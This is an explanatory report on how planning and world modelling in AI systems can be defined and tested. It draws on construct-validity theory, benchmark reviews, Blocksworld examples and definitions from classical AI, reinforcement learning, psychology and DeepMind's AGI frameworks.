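# Defining planning and world modelling in AI systems without requiring human-like processes

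## What is a capability construct, and what does a test of one show?

Planning, in the loosest sense AI researchers share, means working out a course of action towards a goal before carrying it out. World modelling means having information about how an environment's states follow from one another and from an agent's actions. Claims that an AI system can do either rest on tests, and a test supports such a claim only if the evaluator has decided what counts as planning or world modelling. Some definitions depend only on what the system achieves. Others require a certain kind of computation inside it, and some require it to go about the task roughly as a person would. A system with a given test score can therefore meet the first kind of definition but not the others.

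Suppose an evaluator gives a language model (a program trained to predict text) 200 puzzles. Each puzzle describes a few stacks of wooden blocks and a target arrangement. The only move allowed is to take a block with nothing on top of it and put it on the table or on another uncovered block. The model writes a list of moves for each puzzle, a small checking program runs them, and 180 of the lists end in the right arrangement. The evaluator observes these results and infers from them that the model can plan. That claim goes well beyond the results, because it also covers puzzles that weren't in the test, tasks without blocks, and, on some readings, what happens inside the model.

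Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) as if the results were the capability itself, so they treat a high score on one set of mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically.

### Constructs and operationalisations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used "construct" for a postulated attribute of people that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Similarly, a capability construct is the ability that an evaluator claims to measure in an AI system, such as planning. An operationalisation is the choice of tasks and success conditions used to test for the construct. The block puzzles and their checker are one operationalisation of planning, and finding routes on a road map would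 be another.

Cronbach and Meehl use hunger to show the problem with defining a construct as whatever a test measures. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means a need in the animal's tissues will not accept this definition as equivalent, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Similarly, an evaluator who defines planning as the score on the block puzzles removes any doubt about what the score measures, but can then conclude nothing from it about planning itineraries or playing chess.

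On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the laws that connect it to observable facts and to other constructs. The laws may be loose and statistical, but some must have observable consequences. A rough network for planning might include the laws that a system which plans finds a new route when a road closes, makes more errors as the shortest solution gets longer, and does equally well whether the blocks it has to arrange are named after colours or numbers.

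People who use the construct also have to agree on most of the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who means overt assault by "aggressiveness" and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence then convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Two researchers can disagree about planning in the same way if one means reliably reaching goals and the other means searching through imagined future states. More data will not settle their disagreement, because it is about what "planning" means.

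Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the named construct. It is a property of the interpretation rather than the test, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The block-puzzle score may be good evidence that the model will solve more block puzzles but poor evidence that it could schedule a month of building work.

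Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Broader inferences need more assumptions. For the block puzzles, the first inference is from the 200 puzzles to other puzzles drawn in the same way. It holds if the puzzles did not influence the model (through its training data, for instance), if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. With 180 successes in 200, sampling error leaves a range of about 86 to 94 per cent for the success rate. The second inference is to other planning tests, and needs evidence that performance carries over. The third is to planning in general, and needs an argument that these tests capture what "planning" means.

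In their worked example, the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, some steps in such a chain hold better than others. When researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. A planning benchmark could likewise show fairly well which of two models plans better without showing much about how often either would succeed elsewhere.

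### Evidence that a score measures planning

One example in Cronbach and Meehl concerns planning. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients did badly on his maze test after brain operations but showed no impairment on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". His argument depends on the premise that the operations damaged planfulness in particular. If they also damaged patience or hand control, that damage could explain the maze result.

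Other evidence comes from comparing tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses two ideas from Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959). Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between tests of the same construct. For example, models that do well on block puzzles should also tend to do well at finding routes, if both test planning. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of different constructs, so block-puzzle scores should correlate more strongly with route-finding scores than with vocabulary scores. Evaluators cannot assume that discriminant evidence exists, because Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels often correlate as strongly as benchmarks with the same label.

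Correlations can give a rough estimate of validity, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose an evaluator defines planning as independent of vocabulary, and block-puzzle scores correlate 0.40 with vocabulary scores. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of the reliable variance in the puzzle scores is unrelated to planning. If the puzzle scores also correlate 0.60 with a task that everyone accepts as a partial measure of planning, the share related to planning is between 36 per cent (0.60²) and 84 per cent, though the lower bound is tentative. Cronbach and Meehl used these figures in an example about creativity and arithmetic. They call the lower bound tentative because the two tests might overlap in something irrelevant to both.

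A test can also miss relevant parts of its construct or require something outside it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls the first problem *construct underrepresentation*. For example, block puzzles in which every move works as described don't test replanning after a move fails. The second problem is *construct-irrelevant difficulty*, as when a model finds the right moves but gets no credit because it wrote "place" where the checker accepts only "put". The command format is an auxiliary demand, meaning something the task requires that isn't part of planning.

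Suppose a model does well on block puzzles and badly on routes. Cronbach and Meehl allow three readings of such conflicting evidence. The test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong and what looked like one ability may be two, or the experiment may have had a fault. The mismatch alone does not show which reading is correct, but whoever revises the theory or the test must then check the revision on fresh data. This applies both to a critic who decides, after a model succeeds, that block puzzles never required real planning, and to an enthusiast who decides, after a failure, that the route test was unfair.

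### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky used it in 1965 to separate what speakers know of their language from what they say, which includes errors. For an AI system, competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does on a given test.

Success can be misleading because the model may have seen the puzzles, or near copies of them, during training, or because the test may have an easy shortcut. Every block puzzle of the kind described above can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table one at a time, then building the target stacks from the bottom up. With *n* blocks, this fixed recipe never takes more than 2*n* moves, and it involves no comparison of alternatives. If the checker accepts any solution that works, a model that follows the recipe will score 200 out of 200.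 An evaluator can rule out this shortcut by requiring the shortest solution.

Failure can mislead just as badly. Suppose a model has found a correct solution and writes down each move correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A ten-move list will have no errors about 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred-move list about 37 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the model plans poorly on long problems, when in fact it found the right plan and made errors writing it down.

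A determined advocate can use this defence to blame any failure on some auxiliary demand and never give up the claim of competence. To prevent this, researchers can test the demand separately, for instance by giving the model a correct hundred-move list and asking for a copy. If the model copies the list without error, transcription was not the problem and the failure counts against its planning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends baselines of this sort for subtasks, and retries where a strict format could lower a model's score.

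### Three kinds of definition

So far "planning" has stood for whatever the evaluator means by it. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to sort the possible meanings. In his book *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The first is what the system computes and why. The second is how it does so, using particular representations and an algorithm. The third is the physical hardware that runs the algorithm.

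For the block puzzles, the first level is a mapping from a starting arrangement, a set of permitted moves and a target to a list of moves that reaches the target. Many algorithms can implement that mapping. A program can try all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences, and so on until one reaches the target, or it can follow the table-first recipe. For a finite set of puzzles, it can instead retrieve each answer from a lookup table, which stores a response for every input. Each of these algorithms could run on a silicon chip or, in principle, on paper.

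A functional definition stays at Marr's first level. It defines planning by what a system reliably does across a stated range of situations, regardless of how it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on that range. The recipe qualifies as planning if the range covers only block puzzles with any valid solution accepted, but not if it also covers shortest solutions, failed moves and new kinds of task.

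A mechanistic definition also requires, at the second level, that certain internal representations or computations cause the behaviour. For example, it might require that the system represent arrangements it has not yet reached and that its choice of move depend on those representations. The definition must include this causal requirement because a network could contain such information without using it.

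A human-process requirement also belongs to the second level but is much narrower, since the system must reach its result by steps similar to those people use. A chess engine that examines millions of positions a second meets a mechanistic definition that requires search over future positions, but not one that requires considering only a few candidate lines, as a human player does. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a system has no planning mechanism because it does not work as people do.

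Here, "functional" means "defined by behaviour". This differs from functionalism in the philosophy of mind, which holds that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, including its relations to other inner states as well as to inputs and outputs. A functionalist about planning therefore cares about the system's inner organisation, and is closer to what this report calls a mechanistic definition than to a functional one.

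Theories of validity divide along a similar line. Freiesleben contrasts the nomological network with the causal account of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Applied to planning, Borsboom's account comes close to requiring a mechanistic definition. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strong for language models, because studies of their internals have mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition, and prefers the network. But even an evaluator who adopts a purely functional definition has reason to study a system's internals. An evaluator who finds that the 180 solved puzzles came from stored answers can expect the system to fail on new puzzles. Cronbach and Meehl themselves counted the study of how people arrive at their answers as evidence about what a test measures.

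The network can also introduce a subtler human standard. Freiesleben suggests starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which planning tasks such as multistep search problems fall under reasoning, and reasoning correlates with working memory and processing speed. This way, "reasoning" keeps its usual meaning when applied to a machine. But Freiesleben concedes that abilities may be related differently in language models. A model that plans well but lacks an ability that accompanies planning in people would then look like an anomaly, even though nobody had required it to plan in human-like steps.

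### How benchmark papers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark developers handle these issues. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. One reviewer coded each paper using a detailed questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the paper's claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers to standard categories.

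By their count, 78.2 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon they tested, and 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all the papers, 53.4 per cent gave evidence for construct validity, 35.2 per cent compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16 per cent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

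These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and they agreed only 53.7 per cent of the time on whether a paper explicitly defined its phenomenon, and equally often on whether it addressed validity. Bean and colleagues correct these rates for chance, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the yes-or-no question about definitions, the corrected score is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.07. The score for validity is higher, at 0.31, because that question had more than two possible answers. The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the main text, because it lists 225 phenomena coded as contested and 203 as widely agreed, which would put the contested share slightly above half.

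In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) read the review as showing that more than half of the benchmarks rest on a contested definition or none. Either set of counts supports this, though the conclusion is subject to the same disagreement among the reviewers. Branford and Kraft also call many benchmarks "largely useless", which does not follow. A paper can leave its construct undefined and still contain a good test of something, and the review did not measure how well scores predict behaviour elsewhere. Psychology has a similar problem. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so the validity of many popular tests of people is unknown.

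One benchmark in the review shows how much the name given to a capability matters. Bean and colleagues cite *GameTraversalBenchmark* as a test of a single, self-contained phenomenon, the ability to traverse a two-dimensional map. The benchmark paper's subtitle describes it as an evaluation of the "planning abilities" of large language models.

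## What do different fields mean by planning?

Whether crossing a two-dimensional map counts as planning depends on which field's definition an evaluator uses. In classical AI, planning means computing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, planning means using a model of the environment to improve how the system acts. Psychologists and neuroscientists usually use the word to mean imagining the outcomes of possible actions and choosing between them.

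A small block puzzle shows where these definitions disagree. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The target is a single stack with A on B and B on C. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. Moving B onto C first achieves part of the target immediately, but it leaves A at the bottom of the stack, so the whole solution takes five moves.

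Suppose four systems find the three-move solution. A lookup table retrieves the list of moves stored for this start and target. A reactive policy, here a trained neural network that does not look ahead, takes the current arrangement and the target and outputs one move, then does the same with each new arrangement. A breadth-first search program tries sequences of moves, shortest first, until one reaches the target. A language model writes a few sentences of working and then its list of moves.

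AI researchers call puzzles of this kind Blocksworld, and with three blocks the lookup table can be complete. Three blocks have 13 arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with two blocks in a stack and one apart, and six with all three in one stack. Any of the 13 can be the start and any of the other 12 the target, so the table needs 156 entries. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements and about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of start and target. Even with only one byte per entry to encode the first move, the table would take up about 3.5 petabytes. A search program can be as short for ten blocks as for three, and it would never have to examine more than the 58,941,091 arrangements to solve a puzzle. Philosophers have long argued about whether a complete table would count as intelligent, and the definitions below differ on whether using even the three-block table counts as planning.

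### Classical AI: a valid sequence of actions

Classical planning took much of its form from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before a system can take it, and effects, the facts that it adds and deletes. Taking action *a* in state *s* therefore produces the state

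*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old set of facts without the deleted ones and with the added ones. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if the preconditions of each action are true when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, so that all the programs in a new planning competition could read the same problems. A PDDL domain description lists the kinds of facts and actions that a family of problems shares. A separate problem description gives the objects, the initial state and the goal of one problem. In PDDL, the action of moving a block from the table onto another block looks like this:

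```
(:action stack-from-table
  :parameters (?x ?z)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (clear ?z)
                     (not (= ?x ?z)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?z)
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?z))))
```

Here ?x and ?z stand for any two different blocks, and "clear" means nothing is on top of the block. In the example, B can go onto C once C is on the table, because both are then clear. Afterwards C is no longer clear. A full Blocksworld description also needs actions for moving a block from a stack to the table and from one stack to another.

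PDDL describes the problem but doesn't specify how to solve it, so a checker can test a plan without knowing where it came from. The lists from the lookup table, the search program and the language model all pass. The reactive policy is an awkward case because it never produces a list. Its three moves form a valid plan, but only an observer could write that plan down, and only after the last move. If the evaluator requires the plan before the first move, the policy fails unless someone adds a simulator that shows it the arrangement each move would produce.

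Researchers usually expect a *planner* to read a new domain description and solve problems in it, not just produce valid plans for one kind of problem. Suppose the table now has room for only two stacks. The search program reads the new precondition, finds that it can reach only four arrangements (counting the start), and reports that the puzzle has no solution. The lookup table returns the same three moves as before, although the first is now illegal. A network trained under the old rule would make the same mistake if its input didn't indicate the change. The language model can read the new rule, but only a test would show whether it follows the rule.

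The original version of PDDL assumed that every action has one certain result and that the planner knows the complete state. Later versions added quantities, durations and, in one extension, actions with uncertain results. If a block might slip, a fixed list of moves may not be enough, and the system needs a rule for what to do in each arrangement it might face. Reinforcement learning starts from rules of this kind.

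### Reinforcement learning: using a model to improve a policy

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A model is anything that predicts the next state and the reward when the system takes a given action. This definition is mechanistic but broad, since it requires a model without specifying how the computation must use it.

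Value iteration, a standard algorithm, meets this definition. Suppose each move in the block puzzle costs one point. The algorithm gives every arrangement a value, which starts at 0, and repeatedly updates it by the rule

*v*(*s*) ← max over *a* of [−1 + *v*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the arrangement that the model predicts after move *a*. The target keeps the value 0. After four rounds the values stop changing, and each arrangement's value is minus the number of moves it needs to reach the target. From the start of the example there are three legal moves. Putting C on the table leads to an arrangement worth −2, for a total of −3. Putting C on B gives a total of −4, and putting B on C gives −5. The resulting policy therefore puts C on the table.

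The system can do all of this before anyone gives it a puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes planning during training from decision-time planning, in which a system selects its immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. The paper's example of decision-time planning is MuZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead in a model of its environment before each action. A policy from value iteration contains the results of planning, but a system following it does not plan while solving the puzzle.

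Two systems with identical behaviour, and even identical internals, can therefore differ in whether planning produced them. Someone could fill the lookup table by running a search on each of the 156 pairs, which uses a model, or by copying solutions that people found by trial and error. An engineer could train the reactive policy on answers from value iteration, or let it learn from its own attempts without any model. The evaluator cannot tell which method was used from the moves or the finished network, and needs the training records.

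The evidence for decision-time planning is what a system does between receiving the puzzle and choosing a move. The table only retrieves a stored answer, and the reactive policy is assumed not to look ahead. Breadth-first search looks ahead, using the puzzle's rules as its model. From the start, it reaches three arrangements in one move, five new ones in two moves and four more in three, and the target is one of those last four.

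The language model is harder to classify. If it writes "once C is on the table, A is clear", it has predicted a result, and if its next move depends on such predictions, it is planning at decision time. But it may have already selected the moves and then written the reasoning to accompany them, which could produce the same list of moves.

Bush and colleagues note that earlier researchers counted an agent as planning at decision time only if it had an explicit world model. They drop this requirement in their own study of agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The change matters because engineers do not build a separate model of the environment into most trained networks, so under the older definition these networks could not count as planning, whatever they had learned to compute.

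### Psychology and neuroscience: considering outcomes before acting

Psychologists count planning among the executive functions, the abilities that regulate thought and action in pursuit of a goal. A common test is the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. It has three coloured balls and three pegs, which can hold up to three, two and one balls respectively. The participant moves one ball at a time, always the top one on its peg, to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Experimenters often ask participants to work out the whole solution before they start, and may record how long they wait before the first move.

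The test is similar to a three-block puzzle, but with pegs of limited height instead of an open table. Its 36 arrangements give 1,260 pairs of different starts and targets, so a lookup table for it would also be small. A person who solves the hard problems in the fewest moves has probably thought ahead, because people do not memorise all the solutions before taking the test. The same score supports that inference about a machine only if the evaluator has reason to think the machine has not stored the solutions.

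Psychologists who define planning directly usually define it as a process. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. The paper contrasts this with model-free choice, which relies on how the same or similar actions turned out before. The reactive policy resembles model-free choice, so it does not plan in this sense. Breadth-first search does plan, if a program's search counts as mental simulation.

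Since nobody can observe the simulation, researchers mostly fit computational models to people's choices and see which model predicts them best. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an influential experiment, the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one set of options but occasionally to another. When a rare transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner takes the rarity into account and tends to switch, because the other first choice leads to the rewarded options more often. People's choices looked like a mixture of the two. Later researchers argued that sophisticated model-free learning can produce choices that look model-based, and that planning with a mistaken picture of the task can look model-free. So even in people, choices may not establish that planning in this sense took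 place.

Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, define planning more loosely as selecting an action or sequence of actions by how desirable its outcomes are. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* repeats this definition. Read literally, it might include the reactive policy, whose training made moves more likely when they led to reward. But the prediction-learning paper adds that desirability may depend on distant outcomes, so efficient planning needs some form of look-ahead, and this requirement excludes the policy.

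Mattar and Lengyel also reviewed behavioural and neural data on how the brain plans, and found converging evidence across species and kinds of task that it represents future states in a way that fits focused, depth-limited and serial algorithms. Roughly, this means the brain considers selected possibilities one at a time and looks only so far ahead. But they judged the data insufficient to settle more detailed questions about the algorithm. Breadth-first search has no such focus or depth limit, since it tries every legal move and stops only when it reaches the target or runs out of arrangements. It meets the usual psychological definition of planning but doesn't resemble what the brain seems to do.

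### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and puts planning under executive functions. The paper defines planning as "the ability to formulate sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals". It also states that its taxonomy concerns what a system accomplishes and not how, and cites Marr for the distinction. This definition is functional, but the entry on planning adds that the process "can be broadly construed as building up (and pruning) some kind of decision-tree".

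A decision tree represents possible futures. *Approximate planning in spatial search* explains that each node is a possible state and each edge is an action that leads to another state. The tree for the block puzzle starts with one node, which has a branch for each of the three legal moves. With *K* options at each of *N* steps, a full tree contains *K*ᴺ sequences, so a planner for a larger problem has to prune branches that look unpromising. Breadth-first search builds this kind of tree and usually prunes only branches that lead back to arrangements it has already reached.

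The lookup table and the reactive policy can plan if the tree only describes how planning often works, but not if it is a requirement, however well they score. Some researchers treat it as a requirement. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* equates model-based planning with expanding a mental decision tree, and presents methods that evaluate choices without a tree as a way of avoiding planning altogether.

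Burnell and colleagues' mention of a tree is better read as a description than as a requirement. "Broadly construed" and "some kind of" are weak wording for a condition that a system must meet. More importantly, a tree requirement could not change any score, because evaluators don't inspect the system's computations. They give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms. This comparison sets a human standard for results without requiring the system to reach them by human steps.

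Research on human planning also gives reasons not to require tree search. Kuperwajs, Mattar and colleagues call tree search the dominant framework for modelling human planning but allow that some tasks may require planning but not tree search. One alternative they describe is the successor representation, which stores how often each state is likely to follow another. A system can combine these stored predictions with the current rewards to evaluate an action without simulating the steps in between. They place this method at one end of a continuum, with step-by-step simulation at the other.

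*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) departs further from tree search, describing a network that evaluates many possible futures in parallel instead of searching them one by one. Each neuron in the model represents being in a particular place after a particular number of actions. For the three-block puzzle, such a network could have 52 units, one for each of the 13 arrangements at each of four times (now, and after one, two and three moves). Units excite each other if they represent neighbouring arrangements at successive times, and inhibit each other if they represent different arrangements at the same time. Inputs mark the current arrangement and the target, and the activity then settles into a pattern that represents a whole path between them.

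When Jensen and colleagues trained other networks on planning tasks with changing rewards, the networks learned the same kind of solution. This supports the model as an efficient way to plan, but it is still a hypothesis that the prefrontal cortex works this way. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* similarly proposes that a set of neurons can represent all the steps of a plan at once. If Burnell and colleagues required a tree, they would have to deny that such a network plans, even though it uses a model of the environment to work out a route to a goal. If the theory is correct, they would also have to deny that some human planning counts as planning.

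The stricter reading has some support in the entry on reasoning, where Burnell and colleagues write that automatic pattern matching would typically not count. This is a condition on how a system gets its answers, and an evaluator could extend it to planning and rule out the table and the policy. But the planning entry contains no such condition, and for memory they expressly leave the mechanism open because human memory mechanisms may not be relevant to AI. The remark about pattern matching is therefore better seen as an exception that conflicts with their stated approach.

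Without the tree requirement, the lookup table passes any test that uses only three-block puzzles. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test items secret, but this does not help against a table that covers all 156 pairs. They also recommend testing each faculty with several tasks that differ in structure and format, which would expose the table. The reactive policy raises a different problem, because "formulate sequences" could mean producing a whole sequence in advance or producing suitable actions one by one. The evaluator has to choose between these meanings, for example by asking for the full list before the first move.

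Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. If a language model translates a puzzle into PDDL and hands it to a search program, the combined system can count as planning even if the model alone would fail. They concede that the result depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and retries, and compare this to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. They also note that a test of memory for historical events stops measuring memory if the system can search the internet. By the same reasoning, a planning test with a search program available mostly measures how well the model can state the problem for that program. To make a claim about the model itself, an evaluator has to remove the search program.

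The table below applies the definitions to the four systems, assuming that each of them solves every three-block puzzle.

| Definition | Lookup table | Reactive policy | Breadth-first search | Language model that writes out steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical AI: gives a valid sequence of actions | Yes | Only if moves may come one at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Classical AI: solves problems in newly described domains | No | No | Yes | Only if it succeeds in new domains |
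| Reinforcement learning: planning during training | Only if someone used a model to fill the table | Only if its training used a model | No, as it has no training | Only if its training used a model of the environment |
| Reinforcement learning: planning at decision time | No | No | Yes | Only if it chooses moves by predicting their results |
| Psychology: simulates outcomes and selects the best | No | No | Yes, if a program's search counts as mental simulation | Only if it simulates outcomes and chooses by them |
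| DeepMind, tree as description | Yes, for three-block puzzles only | Yes, for the puzzles it solves, if moves may come one at a time | Yes, for problems whose rules it has | Yes, for the range of tasks it solves |
| DeepMind, tree as requirement | No | No | Yes | Only if it builds a tree, in its text or internally |

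## Must a system plan the way people do to count as planning?

Breadth-first search meets most of the definitions in the table above, but a requirement to plan the way people do would rule it out, because nobody solves a block puzzle by trying every legal move. Arguments for such a requirement mostly start from the true premise that how a system finds its plans affects how well it will do on new problems. It is much less clear that the system has to follow the same steps as a person.

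### One ability, many methods

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that physically different creatures can share the same mental state, an idea now called *multiple realisability*. Octopuses get hungry, for example, but their nervous systems are so different from ours that they are unlikely to be in the same physical state as a hungry human's brain. On this argument, hunger can't simply be a certain physical state of the human brain. If the same is true of planning, silicon hardware is no reason to deny that a machine plans.

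This argument concerns hardware, Marr's third level, so it doesn't by itself refute the requirement that a system use human processes, which concerns the algorithm, his second level. Someone who accepts that a chip could plan can still insist that it would have to run the same algorithm as a person. To drop the requirement, one also has to show that systems running different algorithms can have the same ability.

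Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue against what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the tendency to treat any substantive difference between a language model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even when the model does as well as people or better. In their example, a model that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it has no answer for sums outside the table, but one that has learned a general algorithm can, even if people use a different algorithm, because its method works on new numbers.

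In a 2022 study cited by Millière and Rathkopf, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a circular scale, as one adds hours on a clock, but with 113 positions instead of 12. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, then developed a method that also worked on the rest. The method amounts to treating each number as an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric identities. Schoolchildren don't add this way, but it would be odd to say that the network had failed to learn addition on that scale.

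Addition is a favourable example, though, because whether 12 is the sum of 5 and 7 doesn't depend on how anyone worked it out. Some words for activities apply only when the activity is done in a certain way. A driver and a pedestrian both get to the shop, but only the pedestrian walks there. If "planning" also depends on the method, a system could reach every goal without planning.

A definition of planning can require a certain kind of process without requiring the human version of it. Walking, for example, requires legs and steps, but horses and some robots walk without human legs or a human stride. The definitions of planning from reinforcement learning and psychology are similarly general. They require predicting what actions would lead to and choosing by those predictions, which a program can do.

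Anyone who requires a machine to plan the way people do has to say what the human process is. Mattar and Lengyel found the evidence too thin to settle the details of the brain's planning algorithm, so an evaluator would have no precise standard to apply. People also differ. Some report having no mental imagery, and nobody concludes that they can't plan a journey. A close match to human steps matters to a psychologist modelling human planning, but finding out whether a machine can plan is a different project.

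At the other extreme, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want to define intelligence purely by inputs and outputs, so that nobody can reject a system because it doesn't think the way humans do. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, they say that a zoologist's definition of swimming is no use for studying submarines.

They set out to ignore process, but their definition of planning restricts it, though without any reference to how people plan. They say a system plans if it starts from an internal world model in one state and chooses, "in a timely manner", actions that lead to a desired state. An outside observer can't see an internal world model. The time condition is easier to check, since an observer only needs a clock, but its purpose is to exclude a kind of process. Without it, as they point out, a system with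 unlimited time could find the best actions by brute force.

### "Capabilities, not processes"

The same idea appears in Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind framework for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed six principles for a good one. The first is that it should concern capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way.

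Their first reason is that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for judging its impact. They also argue that scientists don't agree on how to detect attributes such as consciousness. Lastly, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, performs well without human-like learning, which suggests to them that brain-like processes aren't necessary. This last reason is the weakest because it assumes that these models' success is progress towards general intelligence, which anyone who requires human-like processes would dispute.

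The argument from measurement may also weaken over time. Morris and colleagues allow in a footnote that research on the inner workings of neural networks could make process-based metrics possible, and that these might matter to future definitions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, treats the principle as a response to how little anyone currently knows about the mechanisms of AI systems. That interpretation fits the footnote, but the argument from impact doesn't depend on this lack of knowledge, because a system that can plan a break-in to a computer network is dangerous whatever goes on inside it.

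However, the argument from impact has a gap, because impact depends partly on break-ins that nobody has tested. Knowing how the system found its earlier plans helps to predict those cases, as it did when the block-puzzle answers came from a table.

### Arguments that process matters

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It converses as sensibly as a person does. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

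Nobody could build this machine. If a judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, the machine would need replies for 10⁶⁰ sequences to cover a 20-turn conversation, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, the machine would be intelligent, and Block expected most people to find that absurd.

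Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, uses the argument to criticise present-day AI evaluation. Any given output could have come from different mechanisms, including reasoning from principles, recall of similar training examples, exploitation of superficial cues, and hybrids that match no human category. The evaluator observes only the output, so Konigsberg concludes that no behavioural evaluation, however well designed, can settle whether a system reasons.

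This is right for a single answer but too strong as a claim about all behavioural tests, because fewer mechanisms can pass a wide range of tests than a narrow one. Konigsberg's own evidence illustrates this. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time dropped, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg describes this as stepping outside the behavioural framework, but the researchers only changed the inputs and scored the outputs.

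Psychologists have long inferred mental processes from behaviour. Konigsberg recounts a 1971 experiment in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times rose linearly with the difference in angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Shepard and Metzler concluded from this behaviour alone that people rotate a mental image.

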